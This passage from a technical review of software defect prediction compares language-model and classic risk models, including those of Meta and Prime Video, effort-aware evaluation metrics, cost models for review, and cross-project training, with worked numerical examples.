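- moving the markers for changed lines to random places

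F1 hardly moved. The largest drop was 0.0126, when Qwen2.5 received reversed tags. CodeBERT never lost more than 0.0034.

The first two distortions are more informative because the researchers applied them only during testing. They applied the other two during training as well, so the models could have learned to ignore the scrambled information. Reversing the edits should also have mattered a lot in this dataset, because nearly two thirds of the clean changes were bug fixes, and reversing most of those would put a bug back.

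The low scores make the result harder to interpret. About 24% of the changes in ReDef are defective, so a model that called every change defective would get an F1 of 0.38. The best model got 0.397. If a model has learned almost nothing, its score has little room to drop when someone reverses the edits.

CodeBERT still ranked changes better than chance. Its precision, averaged over all possible thresholds, was 0.335, compared with about 0.24 for a random order. Reversing the tags changed that average by less than 0.001, so what it had learned did not depend on which lines were old and which were new.

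Both models are far smaller than the agents that Risse and Böhme used to trace bugs, so current models may well do better on this test. The test also takes few resources to run, and a team could try it on its own model before relying on the scores.

### Meta's Diff Risk Score

The text of the code was more useful at Meta, where Abreu, Murali and colleagues predicted which diffs would cause a SEV, the company's term for a severe incident (*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, 2024). Their labels came from Meta's incident investigations instead of SZZ.

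Meta wanted the predictions for code freezes, when it holds back changes because few engineers are on duty or because a failure would affect unusually many people. At first, the release team decided what to hold back. Later, experts listed risky parts of the code, and Meta froze every diff that touched them, including diffs that only edited comments. The Diff Risk Score replaced the list with a model, so that Meta could hold back, or "gate", only the riskiest diffs. Meta gated the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends and up to 50% in periods like Black Friday.

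The first model was a logistic regression with about a dozen features selected by the team from nearly 100. Many belong to the classic families, such as the number of files in the diff and the number of diffs its author had landed before. Others record whether the same file or folder had been involved in an earlier SEV, and whether the code was part of a critical service. The team somewhat preferred features that engineers could understand and act on, even if this made the model somewhat less accurate.

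Abreu and colleagues compared this regression with language models based on Code Llama, which Meta had trained further on its own code. The language models received the title, test plan and code of each diff, but none of the regression's features. Feeding the models' internal representations of a diff into a small classifier worked worse than the regression. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained each model to output "1" after a diff that had caused a SEV and "0" after one that had not, then used the probability of "1" as the risk score.

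The test covered 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023, all later than the training data. Only 305 of them, about one in 600, caused a SEV. The best language model had 13 billion parameters:

| Diffs gated | SEVs caught by regression | SEVs caught by the fine-tuned 13B model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% (57) | 26.2% (80) | 1.40 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% (85) | 42.3% (129) | 1.52 |
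| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% (258) | 88.5% (270) | 1.05 |

Both models are much better than chance, which would catch 5%, 10% and 50%. But SEVs are so rare that nearly all the gated diffs caused none. Of the 9,053 diffs that the better model scored as the riskiest 5%, only 80 caused a SEV, which is less than 1%. This may be acceptable during a freeze, when a false alarm usually delays a diff by a few days. A reviewer would have to read about 113 of these diffs for each one that caused a SEV, although some of the others presumably contained lesser bugs. The half of all diffs that the better model scored as safest still caused 35 SEVs.

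The language model's advantage was probably not luck. In another part of the company, with 160 SEVs of its own, it caught 1.84, 1.5 and 1.05 times as many as the regression in use there at the three levels. It also beat a fine-tuned model with 34 billion parameters at every level. Abreu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's extra training on old diffs, which taught it about changes as well as code. We can't tell from the capture rates whether the model relied on what an edit does or on surface cues, such as the names of fragile services. These models are now several generations old, but Meta later used the score in code review too.

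### Prime Video's test of structure against volume

A newer Amazon study, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), found language models much less useful. The researchers wanted to loosen Prime Video's freezes during live sports. They left out all data about code authors, partly for privacy and partly so that the model would work on projects with no history.

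Their 28 features fall into three groups. The first measures the volume of the change, such as lines added and files changed. The second measures the structure of the code, such as how many functions it contains and how deeply its loops and conditions are nested. The third records the type of change and counts violations of style rules. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to calculate the first two groups because they had found it hard to maintain a separate program for each programming language.

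The dataset contained 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, reached an F1 of 0.846. The best prompted language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.261, although its prompt included the change, its description, the features and six labelled examples. XGBoost reached 0.809 with only the structural features and 0.565 with only the volume features. Leaving out the volume features made no real difference to its score.

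F1 makes the prompted model look worse than it was. Sonnet 4.5 found 78% of the risky changes and XGBoost found 79%, so almost the whole difference was in false alarms. XGBoost flagged about 127 of the 2,980 changes, and Sonnet 4.5 about 740. Catching 78% of the risky changes by reading a quarter of all changes would still be useful to a short-staffed team. Kurup and colleagues also didn't use fine-tuning, which made the difference at Meta, and Sonnet 4.5 is well behind current models.

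There are better reasons to doubt XGBoost's score. The researchers divided the changes randomly into ten groups, then tested the model on each group after training it on the other nine. Each group contained only about 15 risky changes, so catching one more or one fewer moved that group's recall by almost seven percentage points.

Splitting the data into random groups also lets a model learn from changes made after the ones it is tested on, which can inflate its results. Hesamolhokama and colleagues' gradient boosting model had a macro-F1 of 0.720 with random splits and 0.636 when the data was split in time order.

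The effect could be larger at Prime Video. The 149 risky changes came from only 100 code reviews, so two changes from the same review, linked to the same incident, could end up with one in the training data and the other in the test data. The structural features might make this worse because they include the number of lines, comments and functions in the files, which together nearly identify each file. XGBoost could have learned to recognise files that had caused incidents, which would be less useful for new code.

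The regression baseline is also suspiciously weak. Logistic regression scored 0.145, not far above the 0.095 that a model would get by flagging every change. In the Apache comparison, replacing regression with gradient boosting raised macro-F1 from 0.579 to 0.636. At Prime Video, the same replacement multiplied F1 by almost six. Regression may be unable to express the real pattern of risk, but we would also expect a jump this large if the trees were recognising particular files.

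Kurup and colleagues repeated the experiment on Apache data, and their results are hard to believe. XGBoost found 87.5% of the defective changes and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the clean ones. Hesamolhokama and colleagues got much worse results with changes from the same collection, even when they split the changes at random. Something in the Kurup study's set-up probably made the task easier than it would be in real use. Kurup and colleagues plan to run the model during live events without acting on its warnings, which would be a much better test.

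Some independent evidence supports the claim that structure matters more than volume. When Bludau and Pretschner trained on older changes and tested on the most recent six months, their syntax-tree features alone had a higher F1 than the classic features in four of the six projects. But if XGBoost was partly recognising files, that would have favoured the structural features over the line counts. Before adopting a more elaborate model, a team could test it on its own changes in time order and check whether it beats sorting by lines added.

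## Measuring a ranking by the reading time it saves

Sorting changes by lines added scores well on AUC, but a reviewer who follows that order starts with the longest change in the queue. AUC, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 don't measure this reading time because they count changes without regard to length.

The omission matters a lot. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, an ordinary risk model found 67% of the defective changes in six open-source projects. These projects received about nine changes on a typical day, of which the model would flag three or four, and one or two of those would be defective. But when the researchers sorted the changes from most to least risky and stopped after 20% of the modified lines, they had found only 5% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 8% in five commercial ones. Picking changes at random would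 have found about 20%.

The model correctly identified the risky changes, but the riskiest changes tend to be long, so reading a few of them uses up the available time.

*Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (Tunkel and Herbold, 2021) describes other weaknesses of the usual scores. Yao and Shepperd found that about a fifth of the conclusions researchers had drawn from differences in F1 were wrong or misleading. Morasca and Lavazza objected that AUC covers every cut-off between "risky" and "safe", including those where a team would do better to read everything or nothing.

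### Counting lines instead of changes

An effort-aware measure accounts for how much a reviewer has to read, nearly always by counting lines. In the simplest, Recall@20%, a reviewer reads the changes in ranked order until they have covered 20% of all the changed lines. The score is the share of the defective changes they have read by then. The 20% cutoff is a convention that researchers chose because earlier studies had found about 80% of the defects in about 20% of the files.

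PofB20 uses the same budget as Recall@20% but counts bugs instead of defective changes. The two scores differ only when some changes contain several bugs. Many datasets record only whether a change is defective, so researchers often have to use Recall@20%.

Initial false alarms, or IFA, is the number of clean changes a reviewer reads before reaching the first defective one. Researchers track it because reviewers who find no defects in the first twenty changes may stop using the ranking, however good the rest of it is. Several studies treat an IFA of ten as the highest acceptable value.

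Popt covers every budget at once. Imagine a chart with the share of changed lines read so far on the horizontal axis and the share of defective changes found on the vertical axis. A good ranking produces a curve that rises steeply at the left. The best possible curve belongs to someone who already knows which changes are defective and reads those first, from shortest to longest. Reading in the opposite order gives the worst possible curve. Popt shows where the ranking falls between the two:

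Popt = 1 − (area under best curve − area under ranking's curve) / (area under best curve − area under worst curve)

The best order scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a random order scores about 0.5.

### An example with five changes

Suppose that five changes are waiting for review, with 1,000 changed lines between them, and that the team has time to read 200 lines.

| Change | Lines | Risk score | Risk per 100 lines | Defective? |
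|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.8 | 0.20 | Yes |
| B | 100 | 0.4 | 0.40 | No |
| C | 50 | 0.3 | 0.60 | Yes |
| D | 20 | 0.1 | 0.50 | No |
| E | 430 | 0.5 | 0.12 | Yes |

If the team reads in order of risk, it starts with change A and runs out of time halfway through. It might still find the bug, but effort-aware measures count only fully reviewed changes, so the ranking scores zero.

If the team ranks the changes by risk score per line, C comes first, then D, then B. The team reviews these changes, 170 lines in total, and finds one of the three defective ones. The remaining 30 lines of the budget are not enough for A, which comes next.

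The next table compares these two orders with a third, which ignores the risk scores and starts with the shortest change. For Popt, the curve rises evenly while the team reads a defective change.

| Order | Changes finished | Recall@20% | IFA | Popt | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: A, E, B, C, D | None | 0% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Risk per line: C, D, B, A, E | 3 | 33% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Shortest first: D, C, B, A, E | 3 | 33% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

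The risk order has the highest AUC of the three orders and the lowest Popt. A team that chose its model by AUC would pick the only order that finds nothing within the budget.

In the example, change A is almost three times as likely to be defective as C, but ranking by risk per line puts A later because it is eight times as long. If this happens every week, long changes will rarely be reviewed. The measures also ignore how much harm a defect does. The bug in A might charge customers twice, while the one in C puts a button in the wrong place, but finding either would count the same. Kamei and colleagues state that their study gives every defect the same weight.

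In the last row, reading the shortest changes first leads the team to the same three changes as the risk model does, without requiring any training or labels.

### Do trained models beat simple sorting?

Researchers argued about this for several years, starting with the 2013 study, in which Kamei and colleagues responded to their own poor result by training a second model, called EALR, to predict defects per modified line directly. During training, a defective change of 50 lines had a target of 1/50 and a clean change had a target of 0. With EALR, reading 20% of the lines found 28% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% overall.

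Later researchers tried to improve on that 35%. It is well above the 20% expected from a random order, but most of the advantage came from the commercial projects. In the open-source projects, EALR's Popt was only 0.55.

In 2016, Yang and colleagues reported that sorting by a single feature did better. They tried twelve of the classic features, each time putting the changes with the smallest values first. These "unsupervised" methods need no labelled examples. The best one started with changes to the shortest files. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, reran the comparison on the same six open-source projects and got nearly identical numbers. On average, sorting by file length found 43% of the defective changes in 20% of the lines, compared with about 31% for EALR. In Mozilla, it found 36%, compared with 18% for EALR.

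Liu and colleagues later sorted changes by the number of changed lines, again from smallest to largest, and did better still. This is almost the reverse of LApredict, which did well on AUC by putting the changes with the most added lines first. Both results can be right because a long change is more likely to contain a bug than a short one, but usually has a lower risk per line.

Fu and Menzies accepted Yang and colleagues' numbers but disputed their conclusion. Yang and colleagues had pooled the results of all six projects. When Fu and Menzies looked at each project separately, about half of the twelve orders did worse than the best trained model. Sorting by file length was usually best, but in the Columba project it found only 44% of the defective changes, while sorting by how recently people had edited the files found 57%. A team can't tell which order will work best without some labelled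 changes to test them on.

A method called OneWay tries each order on two months of labelled past changes, picks the one with the best scores and applies it to later changes. On average it found 42% of the defective changes, about as many as sorting by file length. This is modest support for using labels, since OneWay needs them only to choose which column to sort by.

Precision shows more clearly where the savings come from. On average, 19% of the changes OneWay selected were defective, compared with 46% of those selected by a random forest that sorted by risk. In five of the six projects, OneWay's selection had a lower share of defective changes than the project as a whole. In Mozilla, for example, the shares were 4% and about 5%.

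A selection like that can still contain a third of Mozilla's defective changes if it contains enough changes. The share of all changes that a reviewer opens is

share opened = recall × base rate / precision.

For Mozilla this gives 0.33 × 0.05 / 0.04, so a reviewer who reads 20% of the lines opens about 41% of the changes. This is a rough estimate, because the recall and precision are medians over many test periods. The changes the reviewer opens are short, but they are no more likely than average to be defective.

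Huang, Xia and Lo's main objection in 2017 was that someone who reads many small changes has to switch context each time, working out what the change is for and how the code around it behaves. They also found that many of the changes at the top of the list were false alarms. *Investigation of Dataset Features for Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2021) sums up their finding as better recall but lower precision.

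Their alternative, CBS, first uses a trained model to separate the changes that look defective from those that look clean. It then sorts the first group from shortest to longest and leaves the second group until the end. A later version, CBS+, sorts by risk per line within each group. In the five-change example, a cut-off at a risk of 0.3 would put D in the clean group. The team would then read C and B, a total of 150 lines, and find the same bug while opening one fewer change. But with a cut-off of 0.5, only A and E would count as risky, and the team would again get only partway through A.

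*Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2024) is the largest of these comparisons. Guo, Shepperd and Li used 72 datasets, 26 of them about changes and the rest about files or classes, and always trained their models on a different project or an earlier version. Their own method, EA-Z, makes a small correction to risk per line.

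The correction deals with very low risk scores. Suppose that a model gives an 8-line change a risk of 0.02 when it could just as well have said 0.01. Nobody would care about this difference in the risk score itself, but it doubles the risk per line and can move the change past hundreds of lines of other code. EA-Z therefore sets a floor under the scores before dividing by length:

adjusted risk = 0.95 × risk + 0.05

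With the floor, the two scores become 0.069 and 0.0595, which are close enough that the order hardly depends on the error. These are the average results:

| Ranking | Recall@20% | Initial false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 62.9% | 21.2 |
| CBS+ with a random forest | 35.5% | 4.0 |
| EA-Z with a random forest | 62.6% | 10.6 |
| EA-Z with the best-scoring model | 63.7% | 13.8 |

Sorting by risk alone, averaged over 16 kinds of model, found only 15% of the defects, but with fewer than two initial false alarms.

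EA-Z finds no more than shortest first does, give or take a percentage point. The floor helps explain this, because it also moves the ranking towards shortest first. Most changes have a risk near zero, so the floor makes up much of their score. If all changes had the same adjusted risk, dividing by length would sort them by length.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, CBS+ found far fewer defects than shortest first, which conflicts with an earlier assessment. Bludau and Pretschner had described CBS+ as the best effort-aware approach, ahead of both EALR and simple sorting, and noted that Yan and colleagues had confirmed this on industrial projects. The disagreement is partly about what to optimise, since CBS+ still had by far the fewest initial false alarms in the table.

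Two findings have held up. First, when reviewers can read only a limited number of lines, reading changes in order of raw risk wastes some of that effort. Second, a trained model can cut early false alarms by a third to a half without finding fewer defects, which might determine whether reviewers keep using the list. Yang and colleagues' stronger claim, that labels are unnecessary, has held up less well, but they were right that much of the apparent performance of effort-aware models comes from picking short changes.

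All these experiments probably also overstate how well the rankings would work in practice, because they sort a large batch of changes at once. In Fu and Menzies's tests, each batch covered two months. A real reviewer has to decide whether to read a change without knowing which changes will arrive later. Bludau and Pretschner, in *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, argue that effort-aware evaluations overstate performance because they neglect this. A team could collect a larger batch before ranking it, but its authors would then wait longer for reviews.

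### Whether lines measure effort

The case for reviewing short changes first depends on the assumption that reading 20% of the lines takes 20% of the time. If reviewers also spend a fixed amount of time on every change, opening it and finding out what it is for, then 20% of the lines will take more than 20% of the time when those lines are spread across many short changes.

The Mozilla figures show how much the fixed time spent on each change could matter. Suppose half of all review time is spent this way and half is spent reading lines. Opening 41% of the changes and reading 20% of the lines would then take about 30% of the total time. A random order would find about 30% of the defective changes in that time, and OneWay found 33%, so almost all of its advantage disappears. The true split is unknown and must differ between teams, but it would not need to be extreme to change which ranking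 is best.

Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca (2025), in *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics*, tested the assumption by modelling effort in different ways. The effort-aware scores sometimes changed a lot and sometimes only a little. Lavazza and colleagues conclude that the measures in use are "size-aware, rather than effort-aware" and can mislead when effort does not depend on size.

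According to Tunkel and Herbold, Shihab and colleagues found in 2013 that the effort of fixing a defect was more closely related to code complexity, and to combinations of several measures, than to the number of lines. But fixing a defect is different work from looking for one. Tunkel and Herbold also point out that most measures of complexity rise with size, so the number of lines could still be a tolerable stand-in.

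Line count may be a worse measure of review time for AI-written changes. An agent can rename a function in 300 places within minutes, which produces 600 modified lines. A reviewer who has seen the pattern can skim the rest for exceptions. A 40-line change to the way a program locks its database could easily take longer to check, although it has a fifteenth as many lines. Ranking by risk per line would put the renaming far down the list, even if checking it would take ten minutes. Line count could also underestimate review time, because each line may take longer to understand than a colleague's would if nobody can explain why the agent wrote it that way. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to time reviewers on both AI-written and human-written changes.

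In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict review effort directly. They collected 33,707 pull requests that coding agents made to 2,807 popular repositories, and measured effort by the number of reviews and comments each one received. They labeled the fifth with the most reviews and comments as high-effort. They trained a gradient boosting model on features available when the agent opens the pull request, such as the number of added lines, the file types and whether the description contains a plan.

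If a team looked only at the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, it would catch 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with 20% for a random choice. This figure isn't comparable with Recall@20%, because the budget here is a share of pull requests. The model's AUC was 0.96 on later pull requests and 0.83 on repositories that were not in its training data.

A pull request's size in lines is a fair guide to effort in familiar projects but a poor one elsewhere. The correlation between size and effort was about 0.6, which is strong but leaves room for other influences. When the models were trained on earlier pull requests and tested on later ones, size alone predicted high effort almost as well as the full model, with an AUC of 0.93. On new repositories, its AUC fell to 0.65. Among pull requests of 124 to 324 lines, half of those that the full model ranked highest were high-effort,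 compared with a third of those that size alone ranked highest.

The model predicts effort, though, not defects. A pull request with no bugs can attract thirty comments because people disagree about names. A pull request that somebody approved without reading counts as low-effort, whatever it contains. People merged 28% of the agents' pull requests in under a minute. Some of them may have read the code beforehand, but a minute is not enough time to review much. A team that used these predictions to decide what to read would mostly repeat past reviewers' habits, including approving small changes with little review.

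Dao and colleagues want maintainers to use predicted review effort to turn away demanding pull requests early, for instance large ones that arrive without a plan. A team could also divide risk by predicted effort instead of by line count, and so rank changes by expected defects per hour of review. It would still need a separate model to predict defects, and a better measure of hours than the number of comments.

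### When a ranking pays for itself

Even with a perfect measure of effort, Recall@20% doesn't tell a team whether to use the ranking, or whether 20% is the right amount to read. The answer depends on how much a bug costs compared with the reading. Herbold (2019), in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, worked out this comparison. The model adds up five costs:

total cost = setting up the system + running it + reviewing the flagged code + bugs in code that nobody reviewed + bugs that reviewers missed

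The sum includes the costs a bug causes, such as lost sales, penalties and emergency updates. It excludes the cost of repairing the bug, because somebody has to repair it whether a reviewer or a customer finds it.

Herbold then asks when using the predictions is cheaper than both of the simple alternatives, reviewing nothing and reviewing everything. The first two costs are probably small, so the calculation leaves them out. Let C be the cost of a bug divided by the cost of reviewing one line, and let q again be the chance that a reviewer spots a bug in the code they read. If each bug sits in one place, the predictions save money when

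lines read / (q × bugs in those lines) < C < lines skipped / (q × bugs in those lines).

In the five-change example, the team that sorts by risk per line reads 170 lines containing one bug and skips 830 lines containing two. If reviewers spot every bug, the ranking is worth using when a bug costs as much as reviewing between 170 and 415 lines. If a bug costs less than that, the team should read nothing, and if it costs more, the team should read everything. If reviewers spot only half of the bugs, the limits double to 340 and 830 lines.

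Now suppose that the team has time to finish change A, the riskiest, and reads nothing else. It reads 400 lines for one bug and skips 600 lines with two. The ranking would be worthwhile only if C were both above 400 and below 300, which is impossible. Change A had the highest risk score and was defective, but the code the team skipped has more bugs per line.

At 300 lines an hour, an invented but not unrealistic speed, reviewing the upper limit of 415 lines takes less than an hour and a half. Many bugs cost a company more than that review would. For those bugs, the calculation favors reviewing everything, which a team short of reviewers has no time to do. The ranking may still be the best way to use the hours available, but the team would save money by finding more hours for review.

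Herbold's calculation uses one average cost for all bugs, because nobody had found a way to predict a particular bug's cost from the code. The general formula still allows a separate cost for each bug, so a company that knows its payment code is more critical than its internal tools could assign higher costs to bugs in the payment code.

Many bugs also affect more than one file. Herbold counts such a bug as predicted only if the model flags all the affected files. In most of the 15 Apache projects in the study, a bug affected around two files on average. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of seeing the problem in each file, and has to see it in both, the chance of a complete fix is 25%. Accounting for bugs that affect several files changed the limits considerably in every project.

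Herbold simulated predictions of varying quality for these projects and found no threshold of precision or recall that separates predictions that save money from those that don't. In most projects, a precision below 25% was good enough as long as recall was high, and no project needed high precision. At 25% precision, a reviewer finds three clean files for every defective one and may feel that the tool is useless, but it can still save the company money.

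The simulated predictions made their errors at random, however. Tunkel and Herbold repeated the exercise with real models on 398 releases of 38 Java projects. They tested whether any of 20 common scores, including F1, AUC and the number of bugs found in 20% of the code, could predict which models would save money. No score or combination of scores did so reliably on new data. They attribute this to a few very large files that account for most of the reviewing cost. Wrongly flagging one of these files wastes more time than dozens of mistakes about small files, but most scores count all mistakes equally. Even the number of bugs found in 20% of the code doesn't measure what a team saves by leaving the rest unread.

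They advise calculating the costs directly. This isn't hard for a team with its own records, since the calculation needs only the length of each change, the model's prediction and any bugs found later.

Tunkel and Herbold tested six models that predicted defects in whole files before a release. In 46% of the cases, a typical model would not save money however much a bug cost. That figure was 37% for the best model, which had learned from earlier versions of the same project, and 68% for the worst, which had learned from other projects. These results may not carry over to predictions about single changes.

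## Whether a model trained on one project works on another

A new project has no past bugs to learn from, and it collects them slowly. Suppose a project receives 20 changes a week and 10% of them are defective. After six months it has 520 changes, but only the older half have had the 90 days that Cabral and colleagues allow for bugs to be found. About 26 of those 260 changes are defective. If people have found half of the bugs by then, the team has about 13 known defective changes to train a model on.

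A team whose project has a short history can use a model trained on projects with longer histories, which researchers call cross-project prediction. This often works badly, because a model that fits one project can be wrong about another in several ways.

### How projects differ

The features can shift, meaning that their values differ between projects. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, describe the changes in eleven open-source projects. In Columba, an email program, the files touched by a typical change are 77 lines long on average, and no change has an average above 1,371. In Gimp, an image editor, the typical average is 2,524. A model trained on Columba therefore has no examples with files as long as those in more than half of Gimp's changes. If the model consists of decision trees, all its thresholds for length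 are below 1,371 lines, so a length of 1,500 lines has the same effect on its prediction as a length of 20,000.

The base rate can also differ between projects. It was 44% in Rhino, which runs JavaScript programs, and 5% in Mozilla. Some of that gap may come from record keeping, since SZZ finds more bugs in projects that describe their fixes clearly. Suppose a model flags 70% of the defective changes and 20% of the clean ones in both projects. Among 1,000 changes at Rhino's base rate, it flags 308 defective changes and 112 clean ones, so 73% of its warnings are right. At Mozilla's base rate, it flags 35 defective changes and 190 clean ones, so only 16% are right.

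Real results are much like this. A model trained on PostgreSQL, a database, ranked changes slightly more accurately in Mozilla than in Rhino, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73. But only 12% of its warnings were correct in Mozilla, compared with 69% in Rhino.

A shift in the base rate is the easiest kind to repair. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the correction is

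new odds = old odds × (odds of a defect in the new project / odds of a defect in the training data).

Kamei and colleagues randomly deleted clean changes from their training data until half of the examples were defective. Their risk scores are therefore based on even odds of a defect, but in Mozilla 5% of changes are defective, which is odds of 1 to 19. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by Mozilla's odds gives 4 to 19, or a risk of about 17%. A score of 0.5 becomes a risk of 5%.

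This recalibration doesn't change the order of the changes by risk, but it can change their order by risk per line. Suppose the change with a score of 0.8 has 40 lines and the one with a score of 0.5 has 20. The shorter change ranks first with the uncorrected scores, at 0.025 per line against 0.020, but the longer one ranks first with the corrected scores, at 0.0044 against 0.0025. A team that divides a score from another project's model by length should therefore recalibrate it first.

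The most harmful difference is a shift in what the features mean. In this invented example, two projects have the same number of large changes and the same base rate:

| Size of change | Changes in each project | Defective in project A | Defective in project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 lines | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 lines or fewer | 800 | 40 | 76 |

In project B, most large changes are translations of menus and help texts, which rarely break anything. A model trained on project A ranks large changes first. A reviewer who reads the top 200 changes in project B finds 4 defective ones, while 200 random changes would contain about 16. The features and the base rate are the same in both projects, so predicting this failure requires labels from project B.

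A similar problem may affect the feature that records whether a change fixes a bug. Kamei and colleagues counted 86% of the changes in Bugzilla, a bug-tracking program, as fixes, compared with 15% in Maven, a tool for building Java programs. Bugzilla's programmers probably don't spend nearly all their time on repairs. The researchers identified fixes by keywords and bug report numbers, so if a project files a numbered report for every piece of work, nearly all its changes will be counted as fixes. The feature would then measure different things in Bugzilla and Maven.

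### Experiments with borrowed models

In 2009, Thomas Zimmermann and colleagues tried 622 combinations of training and test data from 12 open-source and commercial applications. They counted a combination as successful if precision, recall and accuracy (the share of all predictions that are correct) were each at least 0.75. Only 21 combinations (3.4%) succeeded.

A model trained on one project could work on another even when the reverse failed. According to Microsoft's slides about the study, a model trained on the web browser Firefox found 88% of the defective parts of Internet Explorer, with 76% precision. A model trained on Internet Explorer found 4% of the defective parts of Firefox.

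The 3.4% figure makes models trained on other projects look worse than they are, because the standard is very hard to meet even for a model trained on the same project. *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches* (Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski, 2017) applied the standard to 24 published methods on 86 software releases. At least one model trained on other projects met it for 10 releases, nine of which had fewer than 100 classes. Models trained and tested on the same release met it for only 13.

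Those studies predicted defects in files or classes. A 2014 study by Fukushima and colleagues was the first to test models from other projects on single changes, and Kamei and colleagues extended it. Kamei and colleagues trained a random forest on each of the eleven projects and tested it on the other ten, which made 110 pairs. They left out features based on file history and the author's experience, because a new project has no records to calculate them from.

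Models trained and tested on the same project had a median AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 across the 110 cross-project pairs. No model from another project did as well as the project's own, and four did worse than guessing. The worst was the Bugzilla model on Maven, with an AUC of 0.38. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.62. A wrong base rate can't cause this because it doesn't change the ranking, so the features were probably related to defects differently in the two projects. In the other direction, the Maven model had an AUC of 0.66 on Bugzilla.

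The true gap between a project's own model and a borrowed one is probably smaller than 0.10, because the tests gave the project's own model an advantage that the borrowed one lacked. Kamei and colleagues tested each project's own model on random tenths of the project's history, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. The older experiments on files have a similar problem. Hesamolhokama and colleagues cite their own 2025 finding that results within a project can be inflated because the same files appear in both the training and test data and tend to keep their labels.

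For ten of the eleven projects, at least one model trained on another project came within 0.05 of the AUC of the project's own model. But it is hard to know in advance which model will do so. A model's performance on the project it was trained on did not predict its performance on other projects (the correlation was 0.04).

### Choosing, rescaling and pooling the training data

One remedy is to train only on examples that resemble the new project. In *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, Turhan, Menzies and colleagues found few conditions under which a company could use another company's data unchanged, so they filtered it. For each piece of code in the new project, their method finds the most similar pieces in the outside data, ten by default, and trains a model only on those. The method requires no labels from the new project, but without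 them it can't detect when similar code carries a different risk there.

Another remedy, proposed by Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu in 2009, is to rescale the features. Their method takes the logarithm of each feature and shifts the values from one project until the medians match. If Columba's median file has 77 lines and Gimp's has 2,524, a 5,000-line file in Gimp would be treated like a file of about 150 lines in Columba. This helps if risk depends on how long a file is compared with others in its project, but does harm if a 5,000-line file is hard to understand in any project.

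Herbold and colleagues' benchmark compared these methods with the crudest alternative, training on the pooled data from all the other projects. Their first ranking contained an error. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed that one model had a higher average AUC than another but a worse rank. The researchers had misread a statistics package's output, mistaking a measure of the differences between methods for the methods' average ranks. This made the methods look closer than they were, so many appeared to be tied.

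They published the new ranking the same month, in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017). Rescaling by the median stayed in first place. Training on the project itself rose from the lower middle of the table to a close second. Turhan and colleagues' filter, previously second, dropped out of the leading group. Simple pooling did better than 17 of the published methods and worse than six.

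Even the top-ranked method gained little over pooling. Its AUC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher in four of the five data collections and lower in the fifth. It beat models trained on the project itself in a ranking that combined four scores, but on AUC alone those models were sometimes far ahead, with 0.86 against 0.68 in one collection.

Kamei and colleagues tried similar remedies on single changes. To find a training project similar to the new one without using the new project's labels, they took the three features most closely related to defects in the training project and checked whether those features were related to each other in the same way in the new one. They also tried matching projects by facts such as programming language and intended users. In other attempts, they used all ten outside projects, either pooling their changes or training ten models and averaging the scores. For the last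 attempt, a "universal" model, they grouped similar projects and replaced each feature with its rank from 1 to 10 within the group.

The study reports each result as a percentage of the AUC of the project's own model. The last column applies that percentage to a project whose own model has an AUC of 0.78.

| Remedy | Share of the project's own AUC | AUC if the project's own is 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
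| Most similar project, by its features | 88% or more | 0.69 or more |
| All projects pooled | 85–96% | 0.66–0.75 |
| Average of ten models | 85–99% | 0.66–0.77 |
| Universal model | 56–84% | 0.44–0.66 |

The percentages make the models look better than they are, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. A model with an AUC of 0.66 instead of 0.78 keeps 85% of the AUC but only about 57% of the advantage over guessing.

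Pooling and averaging still removed the worst failures, which matters more to a team that can't check a model before using it. With all the projects in the pool, no single project's practices dominate. Limiting the pool to similar projects rarely helped. Kamei and colleagues found no significant difference between the best pooled or averaged models and the projects' own models, but with eleven projects they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They recommend simple pooling, partly because it requires training only one model.

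The universal model failed in the study by Kamei and colleagues, although its inventors had reported results close to those of local models. The inventors had trained it on 1,398 projects, and Kamei and colleagues suspect that their own eleven were too few.

Once a project has some labels of its own, it can combine them with data from other projects. *Empirical evaluation of the effects of mixed project data* tested such mixtures on 73 versions of 41 projects. When a project already had a full history, adding outside data improved predictions by a statistically significant but small amount, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A team with years of records therefore has little reason to add outside data.

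A few local labels may be more useful for choosing and checking a model than for training one. Fu and Menzies' OneWay needed two months of labelled changes to pick the best feature to sort by. Local labels also give a rough base rate for recalibration, and they are the only way to discover that a feature means something different in the new project.

### Borrowed models and sorting by size

The team on a new project can sort its changes by length on the first day, without labels or a model. A model trained on another project is therefore worth using only if it does better than sorting by length.

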